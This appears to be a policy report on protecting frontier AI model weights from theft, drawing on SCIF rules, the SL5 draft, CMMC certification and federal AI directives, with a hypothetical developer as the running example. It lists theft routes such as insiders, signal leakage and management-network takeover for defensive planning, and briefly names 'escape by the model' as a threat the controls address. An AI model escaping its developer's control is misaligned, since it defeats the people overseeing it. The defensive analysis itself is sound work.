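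Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that take longest to arrange. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company can change a password rule in an afternoon, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a finished chip, so chipmakers need to know what a customer wants during the design stage. The draft therefore focuses more on buildings, hardware and staffing than on everyday computer security, which later versions will cover in more detail.

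Developers don't have to adopt the whole of ICD 705 either. The draft lets the choice of rules depend on whether a company wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, escape by the model and the theft of research methods. Soundproofing does much more to protect research methods than weights, because two terabytes of weights are too much data to convey in speech.

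### What ordinary data center standards miss

Developers that don't copy the intelligence agencies can turn to commercial and general government standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most widely used ones, including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit framework. It found that they work well in the environments they were written for but were not designed with AI training in mind.

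Several of its six main gaps come from how training clusters work. Most security tools monitor traffic entering and leaving a data center, but a training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between its own chips, often too fast for ordinary tools to monitor. A management network controls the machines' power, firmware and settings, so an intruder who takes it over can spread across the whole cluster. Only a few companies make the specialized hardware, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security.

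The gap most directly related to theft is in the protection of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves regularly during a long training run so that training can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint contains the weights in portable form, but existing standards barely address who can read or alter it. An inspector who looked only at the finished model could miss dozens of nearly finished ones on a backup system.

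The foundation also found that, outside classified settings, these standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, and that operators may hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because idle chips are expensive. It recommends starting from NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 draft does. In the meantime, it advises operators to treat checkpoint storage and the management network as highly sensitive systems.

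The analysis covers data centers that have one owner and one occupant and are used only for training. The hypothetical developer leases its buildings and uses them to serve the public, so it would have more security gaps to fill.

### Where a data center doesn't fit inside a SCIF

A large AI data center can draw hundreds of megawatts. If each rack used 130 kilowatts, 300 megawatts would run about 2,300 racks, ignoring cooling. A 500,000-square-foot building would cost $175 million to $500 million at SCIF prices, but those prices are for offices and workshops and exclude the thousands of shielded racks that the SL5 draft might require. A 50,000-square-foot enclosure within the same building would cost a tenth as much, so the total depends more on how much has to go inside the enclosure than on the price per square foot.

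Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave through pipes or ducts. The SCIF rules call for as few openings as possible and preferably a single entry point for electricity. At a data center, a single fault or saboteur at that point could stop everything. Several entry points would reduce that risk, provided the company filtered the power at each one so that nobody outside could read the machines' activity from fluctuations in the line. Cooling equipment could stay outside if a heat exchanger at the boundary kept the inner and outer water separate. The SL5 draft does not settle how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several protected areas share.

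Equipment on this scale breaks constantly, and the manufacturers' staff do much of the repair work. The SL5 draft requires two people with the highest vetting to be in a Red Zone at all times, and a fully vetted escort for every outside technician. If the developer had 20 repair visits a day, each lasting two hours with two escorts, it would need 80 hours of escorting a day. That would occupy ten people full time, a third of the 30 employees who would still need the highest vetting after the company redesigned its tools. The developer would do better to vet separate escorts and give them no logins. It could also train its own staff to replace failed parts and destroy any that might retain data.

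A landlord has a say in how a tenant builds secure rooms. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025) advises tenants whose older SCIFs might need radio shielding to check whether they need the landlord's consent, how long the lease has left, and who will pay for the work. Retrofitting a building can cost more than rebuilding, and the occupant usually has to move out during the work, so a developer might have to shut down part of a training cluster for months. The landlord may also want the tenant to restore the building at the end of the lease. If the developer counts the landlord's fence or lobby as security in depth, the SCIF specifications require a formal agreement on how the developer and landlord will work together.

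The hardest mismatch to fix is that AI developers serve the public. Everyone who uses the secrets in a SCIF has permission to be there, while an AI developer may have millions of customers sending questions to the model and receiving its answers. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no publicly accessible systems on its network. It is meant mainly for a company that earns more from having models do AI research internally than from selling access to them.

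A simple limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent theft of the model either. If 100 million people each receive 5,000 tokens of text a day, at about four bytes per token, the answers add up to two terabytes a day, the size of the model. A limit high enough to allow this traffic would also let a thief take the whole file in a day.

Limiting each server separately would work better. If 1,000 servers shared the traffic equally, each would send about two gigabytes a day, and a thief who controlled one of them would need 1,000 days to copy the model. The thief could still copy it quickly by taking over all the servers through the management network, which would therefore need its own protection.

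The chips can add another barrier. A white paper from Anthropic on "confidential inference" describes running a model in isolated hardware that proves which program it is running and restricts what the operator's staff can do. This suits models served to the public because it protects the weights while they are in use. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the makers of current commercial chips do not design them to resist physical attacks, so the chips still need a guarded room.

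### Which thefts the room would stop

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* groups RAND's methods of attack into categories that range from software flaws to bribery. SCIF construction protects well against only some of them.

| Route to the weights | What a SCIF does about it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins and planted devices | Delays and detects intruders, and controls what people bring in | An attack too strong for the guards |
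| Leaking signals, eavesdropping and wiretaps | Blocks or weakens the signals | Poor shielding, or new ways of listening |
| Stolen passwords | Stops remote use if the network is isolated | Use by someone already inside |
| Software flaws | Helps only if the network is isolated | Malicious code in approved software or data |
| Less secure copies | Nothing | Checkpoints, backups and copies on customers' premises |
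| Tampered equipment | Protects the building materials and site | Chips, firmware and network equipment |
| Bribery and threats | Makes it harder to carry data out | People with authorized access |
| Questions to the public model | Nothing | Distillation and other ways to copy its abilities |

An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service would enter the room with his own badge. He couldn't bring his phone, and a guard might find a hard drive in his bag, but the room wouldn't stop him from sending data out if his computer inside had a fast internet connection. The weight enclave's data limit, signed code and two-person approval would do far more to stop him, and a developer could adopt them without building a SCIF.

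Still, physical protection matters more as the other defenses improve. If the company isolates its network and limits its outgoing data, a determined intelligence service may find it easier to tamper with a server or intercept its emissions. It would make little sense for a developer with poor computer security to buy an expensive shielded room first.

### Enclosing only the systems that hold weights

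A company could put everything involved in AI research inside the secure area, or only the machines that hold model weights. The smaller area costs less, has fewer openings to watch and needs fewer people with the highest vetting. It also leaves most researchers in an ordinary office, where they can use the internet and work with colleagues of any nationality.

The SL5 draft puts the weights in enclaves and places the wider research network, including the rooms where people use it, inside Red Zones. This protects research methods and other secrets that could help a rival build a similar model. RAND's researchers considered it reasonable for some companies to enclose only their weights, but this would leave their research methods exposed.

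The main objection, even to the smaller enclosure, is that it would slow research. A researcher who can edit a program and rerun it immediately might make ten attempts in a day. If each change needed four hours of testing and signing, she would make two. The delays would especially affect people who study a model's internal workings, including some who are trying to find out whether it is safe, because they need direct access to the weights.

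Researchers who only need the model's answers would be less affected, because they could send it questions from outside the enclave. The SL5 draft also lets AI models run unreviewed experiments inside the enclave, in confined environments. Developers could prepare common tools in advance, so that a researcher could change the settings of an approved program without getting new code signed. The enclave would therefore hinder some kinds of research more than others, and a company could measure the effect in a trial before committing itself.

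Nevo also worries that a company acting alone would fall behind its rivals, and recommends developing the tools now without necessarily using all of them. Nevo would start with small secure facilities that run models but don't train them, to learn how much the security measures slow researchers down and whether the cooling, escorts and signed code work together. Starting small is sensible, but it can't test everything, because training needs far more machines and moves far more data between them. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

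### The developer's two data centers and office

The Tier 1 minimum suggested earlier was SL4, one level below the SL5 draft's target. The hypothetical developer could therefore start with enclosures for the weights and leave room to strengthen the enclosures later. One of its two data centers trains and stores the flagship model, and the other serves the distilled model to the public. The plan below assumes that tests put the distilled model in Tier 1 as well.

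| Place | Inside the enclosure | Outside it | To settle before construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data center | Training and research machines with weights, checkpoints, encryption keys and the management network | Chillers, generators, loading dock and landlord's offices | How much of the building to enclose, where power and cooling enter, and whether the landlord consents |
| Second data center | Servers that run the distilled model, with a data limit on each | Customer accounts, billing and the public website | How much data each server needs to send, and whether its chips can protect weights in use |
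| Office | A small room for the engineers who manage the weights, and a separate SCIF if the defense contract requires one | Most desks and meeting rooms | Whether to protect research methods as well |

If the developer also offers the flagship model to paying customers, it should run those copies on separate servers with their own limits. Combining them with the training machines would force the developer to loosen the limit on everything.

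The two rooms at the office should stay separate because they follow different rules. The SCIF would exclude anyone without the right clearance, but the weights room could admit the nine foreign nationals who might be among the 30 people with the highest level of access. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to vet people from other countries to an equivalent standard. The company would have to settle this before planning shifts, or it might find that too few people could enter the weights room.

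The company could save money on soundproofing in its data centers by banning confidential discussions on the server floor. But it should not use the slower alarm response times allowed for closed storage. The weights stay on running machines after everyone goes home, so an empty server hall resembles open storage.

Some decisions are hard to reverse, so their order matters. Before the architect starts the design, the company needs to list every system that must read the weights, including those that make backups. That list determines the size of the enclosure, and therefore the cooling, the power and the number of escorts. The company should also get the landlord's agreement and choose an assessor before it orders shielding, since either could reject the design. If the landlord refuses, it may be cheaper to move the flagship when the lease ends than to rebuild around it.

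## Certifying computer security: the defense contractor maturity levels

Guarding a room does little to stop an intruder who comes in over the network. Defense contractors also face this risk, because they keep sensitive government files on their own computers and foreign states try to steal them. The Pentagon addresses it through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. At its lower levels, the program only checks whether contractors have taken the security measures their contracts already require.

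The Pentagon planned to have outside assessors do much of this checking from November 10, 2026. It suspended the plan four months earlier, so most contractors still assess themselves.

### What each level protects

The levels rise with the sensitivity of the information. Level 1 covers federal contract information, which is nearly anything a company receives or produces under a government contract that isn't meant for the public. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Engineering drawings for a weapon part are a typical example. Level 3 covers the CUI that matters most, such as information about critical weapons programs.

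| Status | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| Level 2, certified | The same 110 | An authorized private firm | Every three years |
| Level 3 | The same 110, plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment center | Every three years |

The 15 requirements are basic precautions, such as running antivirus software and escorting visitors, and a contractor must meet all of them. The 110 come from a NIST publication, SP 800-171, and include multifactor login, activity logs and a plan for handling break-ins. The last 24 come from a companion publication, SP 800-172.

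A contractor must have the required status before it can win the contract. The final rule (Department of Defense, 2024) also applies this requirement to subcontractors at every tier that handle the information. Cloud providers that hold CUI for a contractor must meet a separate federal standard. A rule for model weights could extend in the same way to a cloud company or customer that stores a copy.

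The first of the program's four phases began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Phase 2 would have brought in the private assessors a year later, and Phase 3 would have added Level 3 in November 2027. From November 2028, Phase 4 would have put the requirements into every contract they apply to.

### Scoring a contractor

A contractor that meets all 110 requirements at Level 2 scores 110. Each missed requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on how much harm the gap could do. Because many requirements are worth five points, a contractor that did almost nothing could score as low as −203.

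A contractor with a few gaps can still win contracts if it gets conditional status. To qualify, it must score at least 88 points, which is 80 percent of the maximum, and the rules must allow it to postpone every remaining gap. In general, it can postpone only one-point requirements, and it cannot postpone some of those, including escorting visitors and keeping logs of who enters the building. The main exception to the one-point limit is encryption. A contractor that encrypts its files with software the government has not validated loses three points but may fix the problem later.

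Suppose a contractor has seven gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| It doesn't scan its systems for known weaknesses | 5 |
| It doesn't screen people before giving them access to CUI | 3 |
| It encrypts CUI with software that the government has not validated | 3 |
| It doesn't limit failed login attempts | 1 |
| It doesn't lock idle screens | 1 |
| It lets people reuse old passwords | 1 |
| It doesn't divide sensitive duties between people | 1 |

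The contractor loses 15 points and scores 95, above the minimum of 88. It still fails because it can't postpone the scanning or the screening. If it fixes those two gaps, its score rises to 103 and it can get conditional status with the other five gaps still open. A second contractor with 25 one-point gaps would score 85 and fail on the total, even if each gap were one it could postpone.

Conditional status lasts 180 days. A second assessment then has to confirm that the contractor has closed every gap. If it hasn't, the status expires and the Pentagon can use its ordinary remedies for a breach of contract.

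This system rightly gives some requirements an effective veto, since a high total can hide a serious gap. Y-12 had excellent ratings even though a camera was broken where the activists cut the fence. A regulator of AI developers could apply the same veto to requirements that directly protect the weights from theft. The 180 days would be harder to justify, because a company can lose its whole model in one night.

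### The annual affirmation and the False Claims Act

After each assessment, a senior company official must affirm that the company still meets the requirements. At Levels 2 and 3, a senior official must also affirm this every year after the assessment. The company's status lapses if an affirmation is missed. Self-assessment scores and affirmations go into a Pentagon database that contracting officers check before they award contracts.

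A false entry can expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so signing without asking any questions does not protect an executive. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

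In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement.

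The gap of 246 points shows that a self-assessment can be badly wrong, although one company that was caught can't show how common such errors are. The case took more than two years to come to light and another two to settle, and a thief could have used that time. The threat of a lawsuit gives honest executives a reason to check more carefully, but it does little to detect intruders.

This form of liability also depends on government money. An AI developer that sold nothing to the government could exaggerate its security without making any false claim for payment. A baseline for private developers would therefore need its own penalty for false affirmations, and preferably a reward for employees who report them.

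### Why the Pentagon wanted outside assessors

Contractors have had to meet the requirements for CUI since the 2010s, but for years the Pentagon mostly took their word for it. In July 2019 its Inspector General published an audit of a small group of contractors, chosen by judgment rather than at random. The auditors found contractors that did not use multifactor login or enforce strong passwords. Some did not fix known weaknesses, protect CUI on removable drives or lock accounts after repeated failed logins. Pentagon offices also did not always know which of their contracts involved CUI.

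The sample was too small to give a failure rate for the whole industry, but it showed that a signed contract was poor evidence of security, because the companies had already agreed to take these ordinary precautions. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) traces CMMC to that audit. The Pentagon's own inspectors, at its Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, had assessed 357 of its roughly 200,000 suppliers by the time of the 2024 rule.

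Private assessors were supposed to make up the difference. They are not fully independent, because the company being assessed chooses and pays them. But an assessor that passed everyone could lose its authorization, and the government center assesses each of these firms before it can begin work. Private assessors are therefore more credible than the contractor's own manager, but somewhat less so than a government inspector.

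The Pentagon was slow to build this system. It announced CMMC in 2019 and issued a first version in 2020. After receiving about 750 public comments, it reviewed the program internally and then simplified it. The final rule came in October 2024, and the rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect in November 2025. Seven years after the audit, contractors still did not generally need an outside assessment to win contracts.

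### What happened to Phase 2

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". The Pentagon kept the self-assessments and set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days.

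According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, a second memo instructed contracting officers to remove requirements for private certification and for Level 3 from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The Pentagon therefore suspended both the level that small companies had complained about and the only level aimed at advanced persistent threats.

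Contractors must still protect the information by meeting the 110 requirements, and the government may still choose some contractors for inspection. Byte Back adds that contractors' self-assessment scores could become evidence in investigations under the False Claims Act. On the day of the announcement, American agencies and their foreign partners warned that Russian hackers were attacking badly configured routers in the defense industry and elsewhere.

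One reason for the suspension was a shortage of assessors. In December 2025 the 92 authorized firms had a total of 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead a team. According to estimates in the 2024 rule, about 8,350 medium and large companies would need certification, besides tens of thousands of small ones. The medium and large companies alone would need almost 2,800 assessments a year, or about 30 per authorized firm. By May 2026 the number of firms had grown only to about 100, and experts quoted by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, thought the program needed thousands.

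In March, GAO found that Pentagon officials had not worked out what to do if the private sector couldn't supply enough assessors. The officials had pointed to waivers, but GAO thought frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. The Pentagon agreed to make a plan. Four months later its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" among the reasons for stopping, as MeriTalk reported.

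The task force asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and perhaps a narrower version of Phase 2. These were still options with no date set, so November 10 passed without the change that contractors had spent years preparing for.

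Some companies are still pursuing certification despite the pause. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents were continuing toward Level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin, the company behind the survey, sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

### What small companies objected to

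Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense industry, and they complained most about cost. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small company about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). GAO cites Pentagon estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for an assessment, depending on the type.

The two estimates probably count different costs. The Pentagon left out the cost of installing the 110 security measures because it treated them as an existing duty. A machine shop that had never installed them would face that cost together with the cost of certification when CMMC took effect, even if the duty to install them was older.

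Supporters of the program reply that this bill is for security the companies had already promised. The responses to the Pentagon give them some support. In its blog post *CMMC Pause*, Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and confusion about which information needed protection. Some objected to assessors' fees, but these were one expense among several.

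Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, makes a related case against loosening the standard. She is a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create the program. The Cyber AB, which authorizes the assessors, wants to keep private assessment but supports reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. Arrington and the Cyber AB both have a stake in the program's survival, and small contractors have a stake in its suspension.

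The supporters are right about the cause of most of the cost, but a small supplier with thin margins may still be unable to afford it and leave the defense business. Suspending the assessments saves such a supplier only the assessor's fee. It rewards the wrong companies, because those that never installed the security measures and now expect nobody to check save much more.

Davies argues more convincingly that CMMC relies too heavily on assessments at a single point in time. A contractor can be secure on the day of the visit and careless a month later. But a Level 2 self-assessment also happens only every three years, so removing the assessor doesn't make the checks any more frequent. Automatic monitoring or surprise visits would address her complaint more directly.

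The cost objection is weak for frontier AI developers, since even $593,800 is less than 1 percent of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. The shortage of assessors also matters less, because there are few such developers. Cost could still be a problem for their small suppliers if a rule passed every duty down the supply chain, as CMMC does.

### Level 3 and the attacker it names

RAND counted the federal requirements for CUI among the measures for SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees. Level 3 of CMMC is designed for a stronger attacker, but its 24 extra requirements bring a contractor only part of the way to SL4.

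| Defense | CMMC Level 3 | RAND's upper levels |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the network | Secure tools for moving data between security zones | Hardware limits on the amount (SL4) |
| Isolation | Physical or logical, as the contractor chooses | Complete network isolation outside production use (SL5) |
| Files in use | No special hardware | Hardware that protects the weights during use (SL4) |
| Independent layers | No set number | Four (SL4) or eight (SL5) |
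| Insiders | Protection for systems when damaging information emerges about someone with access | Insider threat program, carried up from SL3 |
| Detection | A security center running around the clock, and active searches for hidden intruders | A watch on every copy of the weights, carried up from SL2 |

Level 3's strongest requirements are for detection. It also requires break-in tests at least once a year, checks on suppliers, and a response team that the company can deploy within 24 hours. These measures would help any AI developer, and a regulator would have no reason to write its own versions.

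NIST assumed that attackers would sometimes get in, so it designed the requirements to limit the damage and help the company recover, as well as to make entry harder. This makes sense for a contractor with thousands of drawings, because a thief might escape with only a few. It is less useful for a single file that is worth stealing whole. Without a hardware limit on outgoing data, the thief would have the file long before the response team could act, and the team would mostly be investigating the theft.

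The Pentagon also left out some of the requirements that would help most against a recruited employee. Level 3 uses 24 of the 35 requirements in NIST's companion publication. The 11 it omits include two-person approval for sensitive operations, closer screening of staff, and monitoring of individuals for unusual behavior. Level 2 does require contractors to train staff to recognize insider threats and to look for unauthorized use of their systems, but a recruited employee already has authorized access.

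Level 3 would make a state hacking group work harder and raise the chance of catching it, but it does not require defenses that would reliably stop one. A developer that met every requirement could still fall short of SL4. The easiest improvement would be to add two-person approval, since NIST has already written that requirement. The hardware measures would take longer because a contractor may have to wait for a manufacturer to build them.

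### Section 1513 and an AI security framework

Congress has already told the Pentagon to adapt its contractor rules to AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework covers physical security as well as computer security.

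The law's definition of the protected asset covers a system's source code and model weights, along with the data, methods and software used to develop it. This definition matches a developer's actual secrets much more closely than CUI does. The framework must address insider threats, weaknesses in the supply chain, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. It must also scale the requirements to the risk, with the strictest for the highly capable models that the most capable attackers are likely to want.

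Congress wanted the framework to draw on NIST's existing standards and extend Pentagon programs such as CMMC, rather than create a wholly separate regime. The Pentagon would then put the requirements into contracts through its procurement rules. The requirements would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, whereas the AI security guidance in the intelligence authorization act is voluntary.

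The law required a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for changing contracts. Less than a month after the report was due, the Pentagon suspended most of the program that the framework was supposed to extend. The legal order to write the framework still stands, and its requirements could be added to the self-assessments and contract clauses, but the suspension removed the means of checking whether contractors meet them.

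The Pentagon would have to choose who assesses AI developers. Its own assessment center would be a better place to start than the private firms that certify contractors at Level 2. Those firms know the 110 requirements well, but probably few of their assessors have ever seen a training cluster. The government center already assesses contractors at Level 3, and a handful of frontier developers would add little to its workload. It would need to hire people who understand how model weights move between machines, and give them time to try stealing a dummy file.

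An AI security framework tied to CMMC may be as slow to develop and update as CMMC itself. The program has taken seven years, and its Level 3 requirements date from 2021. Starting from nothing would probably be even slower, though, and contractors already understand the existing controls. The Pentagon could reduce delays by keeping the basic controls in CMMC and putting the AI requirements in an annex that it can update separately.

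### A perfect score at the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer receives some CUI under its defense contract, such as technical data about a military system. The company stores this data on a small separate network that only the 20 engineers on the contract can use. It meets all 110 requirements there and reports a perfect score. Its security chief signs the affirmation, which is entirely accurate.

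The score does not cover the model weights. The federal definition of CUI excludes information that a company holds in its own systems, unless it came from a government agency or was created for one. The developer trained its flagship model with its own money for its own customers, so the weights are not CUI. Assessors would examine the separate network and the tools that protect it, and would have no reason to visit the training cluster.

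As with classified documents, the rules could cover a copy of the model trained on the military data, but they would not cover the original flagship model.

Section 1513 would change more, but only if the Pentagon acquires the model. If the Pentagon buys use of the flagship model, its weights become part of a covered system, and the new contract clause could require the developer to protect them. The law's definition probably doesn't cover the weights if the contract is for engineering advice.

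The wording of that clause would determine how much protection the company needs. CMMC applies to the systems that hold the government's information. If the Pentagon took the same approach here, the clause might cover only the servers that run the model for military users, and the thief would take a copy stored elsewhere. A better clause would cover every system that holds or can read the weights. At this company, that means the training cluster, the checkpoints, the backups and any servers that offer the flagship to paying customers. The clause would also need to name the distilled model, because its weights are a different file.

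The clause should also change the scoring. Level 3 does not require a limit on outgoing data, so the developer would lose no points for lacking one. If the Pentagon added that requirement and made it worth five points, the developer could not postpone meeting it, however well it did on passwords and screen locks. Two-person approval for copying the weights should also be a five-point requirement. The developer could have 180 days to finish its paperwork, but it should have to close any gap on a direct route to the weights before it trains the next model.

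## What the operator owes and what the state owes

A contract clause can set out a developer's duties, but the developer also needs help that only a government can provide, such as warnings about foreign intelligence services and searches of FBI records. The older regimes divide security work between operator and state in different ways.

| Task | Weapons sites | Facility clearances and SCIFs | CMMC | Chemical plants (to 2023) | Pathogen laboratories |
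|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies threat information | Energy Department | Government agencies | Pentagon, in outline | DHS and the plant | The laboratory, with advice from police and others |
| Designs the measures | Contractor, with federal approval | Mostly the government | NIST sets requirements, contractor chooses the means | The plant, to meet 18 standards | The laboratory, above fixed minimums for Tier 1 |
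| Vets people | Energy Department | DCSA | Contractor | Employer, plus a federal watchlist check | FBI, plus the employer for Tier 1 |
| Responds to an attack | Contractor's armed guards | Company's guards or alarm service | Contractor | Plant staff and police | Guards or police |
| Inspects | Energy Department | DCSA or the accrediting official | Mostly the contractor itself | DHS | CDC or Department of Agriculture |
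| Pays | Government | Company, which may recover costs through its contracts | Company, which may recover some costs | The plant | The laboratory |
| Answers for an attack beyond the baseline | Government, as owner | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule |

The last two rows matter most for AI. Developers could afford a good deal of security but might not choose to buy it, and the attackers they most need to stop may be too strong for any company to handle.

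### Contracts, bans and ownership

The government can impose security duties because it has something the operator wants, because it forbids anyone to hold the asset without registering, or because it owns the site.

Facility clearances, SCIFs and CMMC depend on government contracts and secrets, so a developer that declines government work has no duties under them, however dangerous its model is. Few leading developers decline such work now. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on its June 2026 AI directive, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. But a company can let such an agreement lapse, which would also end its duties.

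The pathogen rules depend on a ban on unregistered possession, which applies even to a laboratory that has never taken federal money. Nuclear plants likewise need a license. The chemical program was less strict, since a plant could buy chlorine without prior approval, but its duties also depended on what the plant held. A similar law for AI would cover a developer that refused all government business, and only Congress could pass it.

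Because the Energy Department owns its sites, it can write security requirements into the contracts of the companies that run them. That ownership gives the government no power over a developer whose data center is on private land. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites, including the Oak Ridge Reservation, where Y-12 is located, to host private AI data centers. It could put security terms in the leases for those sites, but a developer that disliked the terms could build elsewhere.

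The hypothetical developer has one defense contract and two commercial leases. If it gave up the contract, only a ban on holding unregistered frontier model weights would still bind it.

### From a lost contract to prison

The penalties vary as much as the powers behind them. The amounts below, except for the chemical fine, are the statutory maximums before adjustments for inflation.

| Regime | What the operator or its staff can face |
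|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Loss of the clearance and of new classified contracts. Ten years in prison for a person whose gross negligence lets someone steal national defense information |
| CMMC | Loss of new contracts. For false claims, three times the government's losses plus $5,000 to $10,000 per claim |
| Weapons sites | Loss of the contract or part of its fee. $100,000 per violation of the rules on protecting secrets |
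| Nuclear plants | Loss of the license. $100,000 per violation for each day it continues |
| Chemical plants (to 2023) | Closure. More than $41,000 a day |
| Pathogen laboratories | Loss of registration. $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organization. Five years in prison for possession without registration, and ten for a "restricted person" |
| California's AI law | $1 million per violation |

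Losing a contract could put a machine shop that makes only missile parts out of business, but it might barely affect a frontier developer with a large commercial income.

Fixed fines have a similar weakness. The $500,000 maximum fine for a laboratory is about 0.6 percent of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. Daily fines add up faster. At $41,000 a day, a developer that left a security gap open for a year would owe about $15 million, often more than the repairs would cost. The strongest civil penalty would be an order to stop training new models until the company closed the gap, similar to an order closing a chemical plant.

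Prison is a reasonable penalty for someone who knowingly hides a dangerous model from the regulator, as it is for someone who keeps an unregistered pathogen. But it would be a poor response to an honest security failure, because engineers who feared prosecution would have a reason to conceal a break-in.

Under the Economic Espionage Act, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can get up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The act also places a slight security duty on the owner, because information counts as a trade secret only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. If a developer took none, prosecutors might have no case. But measures that meet this standard can still be far too weak to stop an intelligence service.

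### Who pays for the guards and the inspectors

The government pays for everything at the weapons sites, so spending on guards competes with the department's other spending. Rising costs contributed to cuts in oversight before the Y-12 break-in.

A cleared contractor usually pays for security first and recovers some of the money later. If its contract reimburses costs, it can charge reasonable security expenses to the government. A standard clause lets it ask for a higher price if officials tighten the rules for classified work during the contract. The government pays for clearance investigations. Under CMMC, a contractor that needs a private assessment hires the assessor.

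Chemical plants and pathogen laboratories had no government customer to bill, so they paid for their own locks, alarms and fences, although a university laboratory may pass some of the cost to whoever funds its research. The government ran the record checks.

Nuclear plants pay for their own guards and also pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget. An AI regulator could charge developers similar fees. If it employed 50 inspectors at a full cost of $300,000 each a year, it would need $15 million annually, or $3 million from each of five Tier 1 developers. Developers could not shop around for a lenient inspector, as contractors can under CMMC, because the law would set the fee and the regulator would choose the inspectors.

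It seems fair for a developer to pay for the ordinary protection of an asset that earns it money. Public funding is easier to justify where one company's spending would mostly benefit others. For example, if a developer financed a chip that resists physical tampering, every rival that bought the chip would benefit too, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

### What the government has offered AI developers

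President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA gathers foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

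The memorandum lists six kinds of help:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and computer security at data centers
- technical support like that for defense contractors

The last item already has an example. The NSA gives defense contractors free services that block connections to known malicious websites and look for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet.

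This list covers much of what the invented developer cannot get for itself. The developer could learn which tools a foreign service was using, have a capable team try to steal a dummy file, and get help checking the 30 people who would still be able to copy the weights. Nobody has to provide or accept any of this help, though. A company that isn't "willing" can ignore the offer. The agencies must develop partnerships, but these only "may include" the six kinds of help, and all of it depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum also gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

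Section 5(e) orders a set of baseline AI security practices, but only for the "national security enterprise", a term that covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It does not cover a commercial developer's own training cluster.

Three days earlier the president had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It deals mainly with models that are good at hacking. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which of these count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to help agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

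The order's stated policy includes protecting American know-how from theft, but the order sets no level of security for the developer. Its only specific safeguards for the models cover the government's access, which must come with suitable protection against hackers and insiders. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model, so the order cannot serve as the ban on unregistered weights described above.

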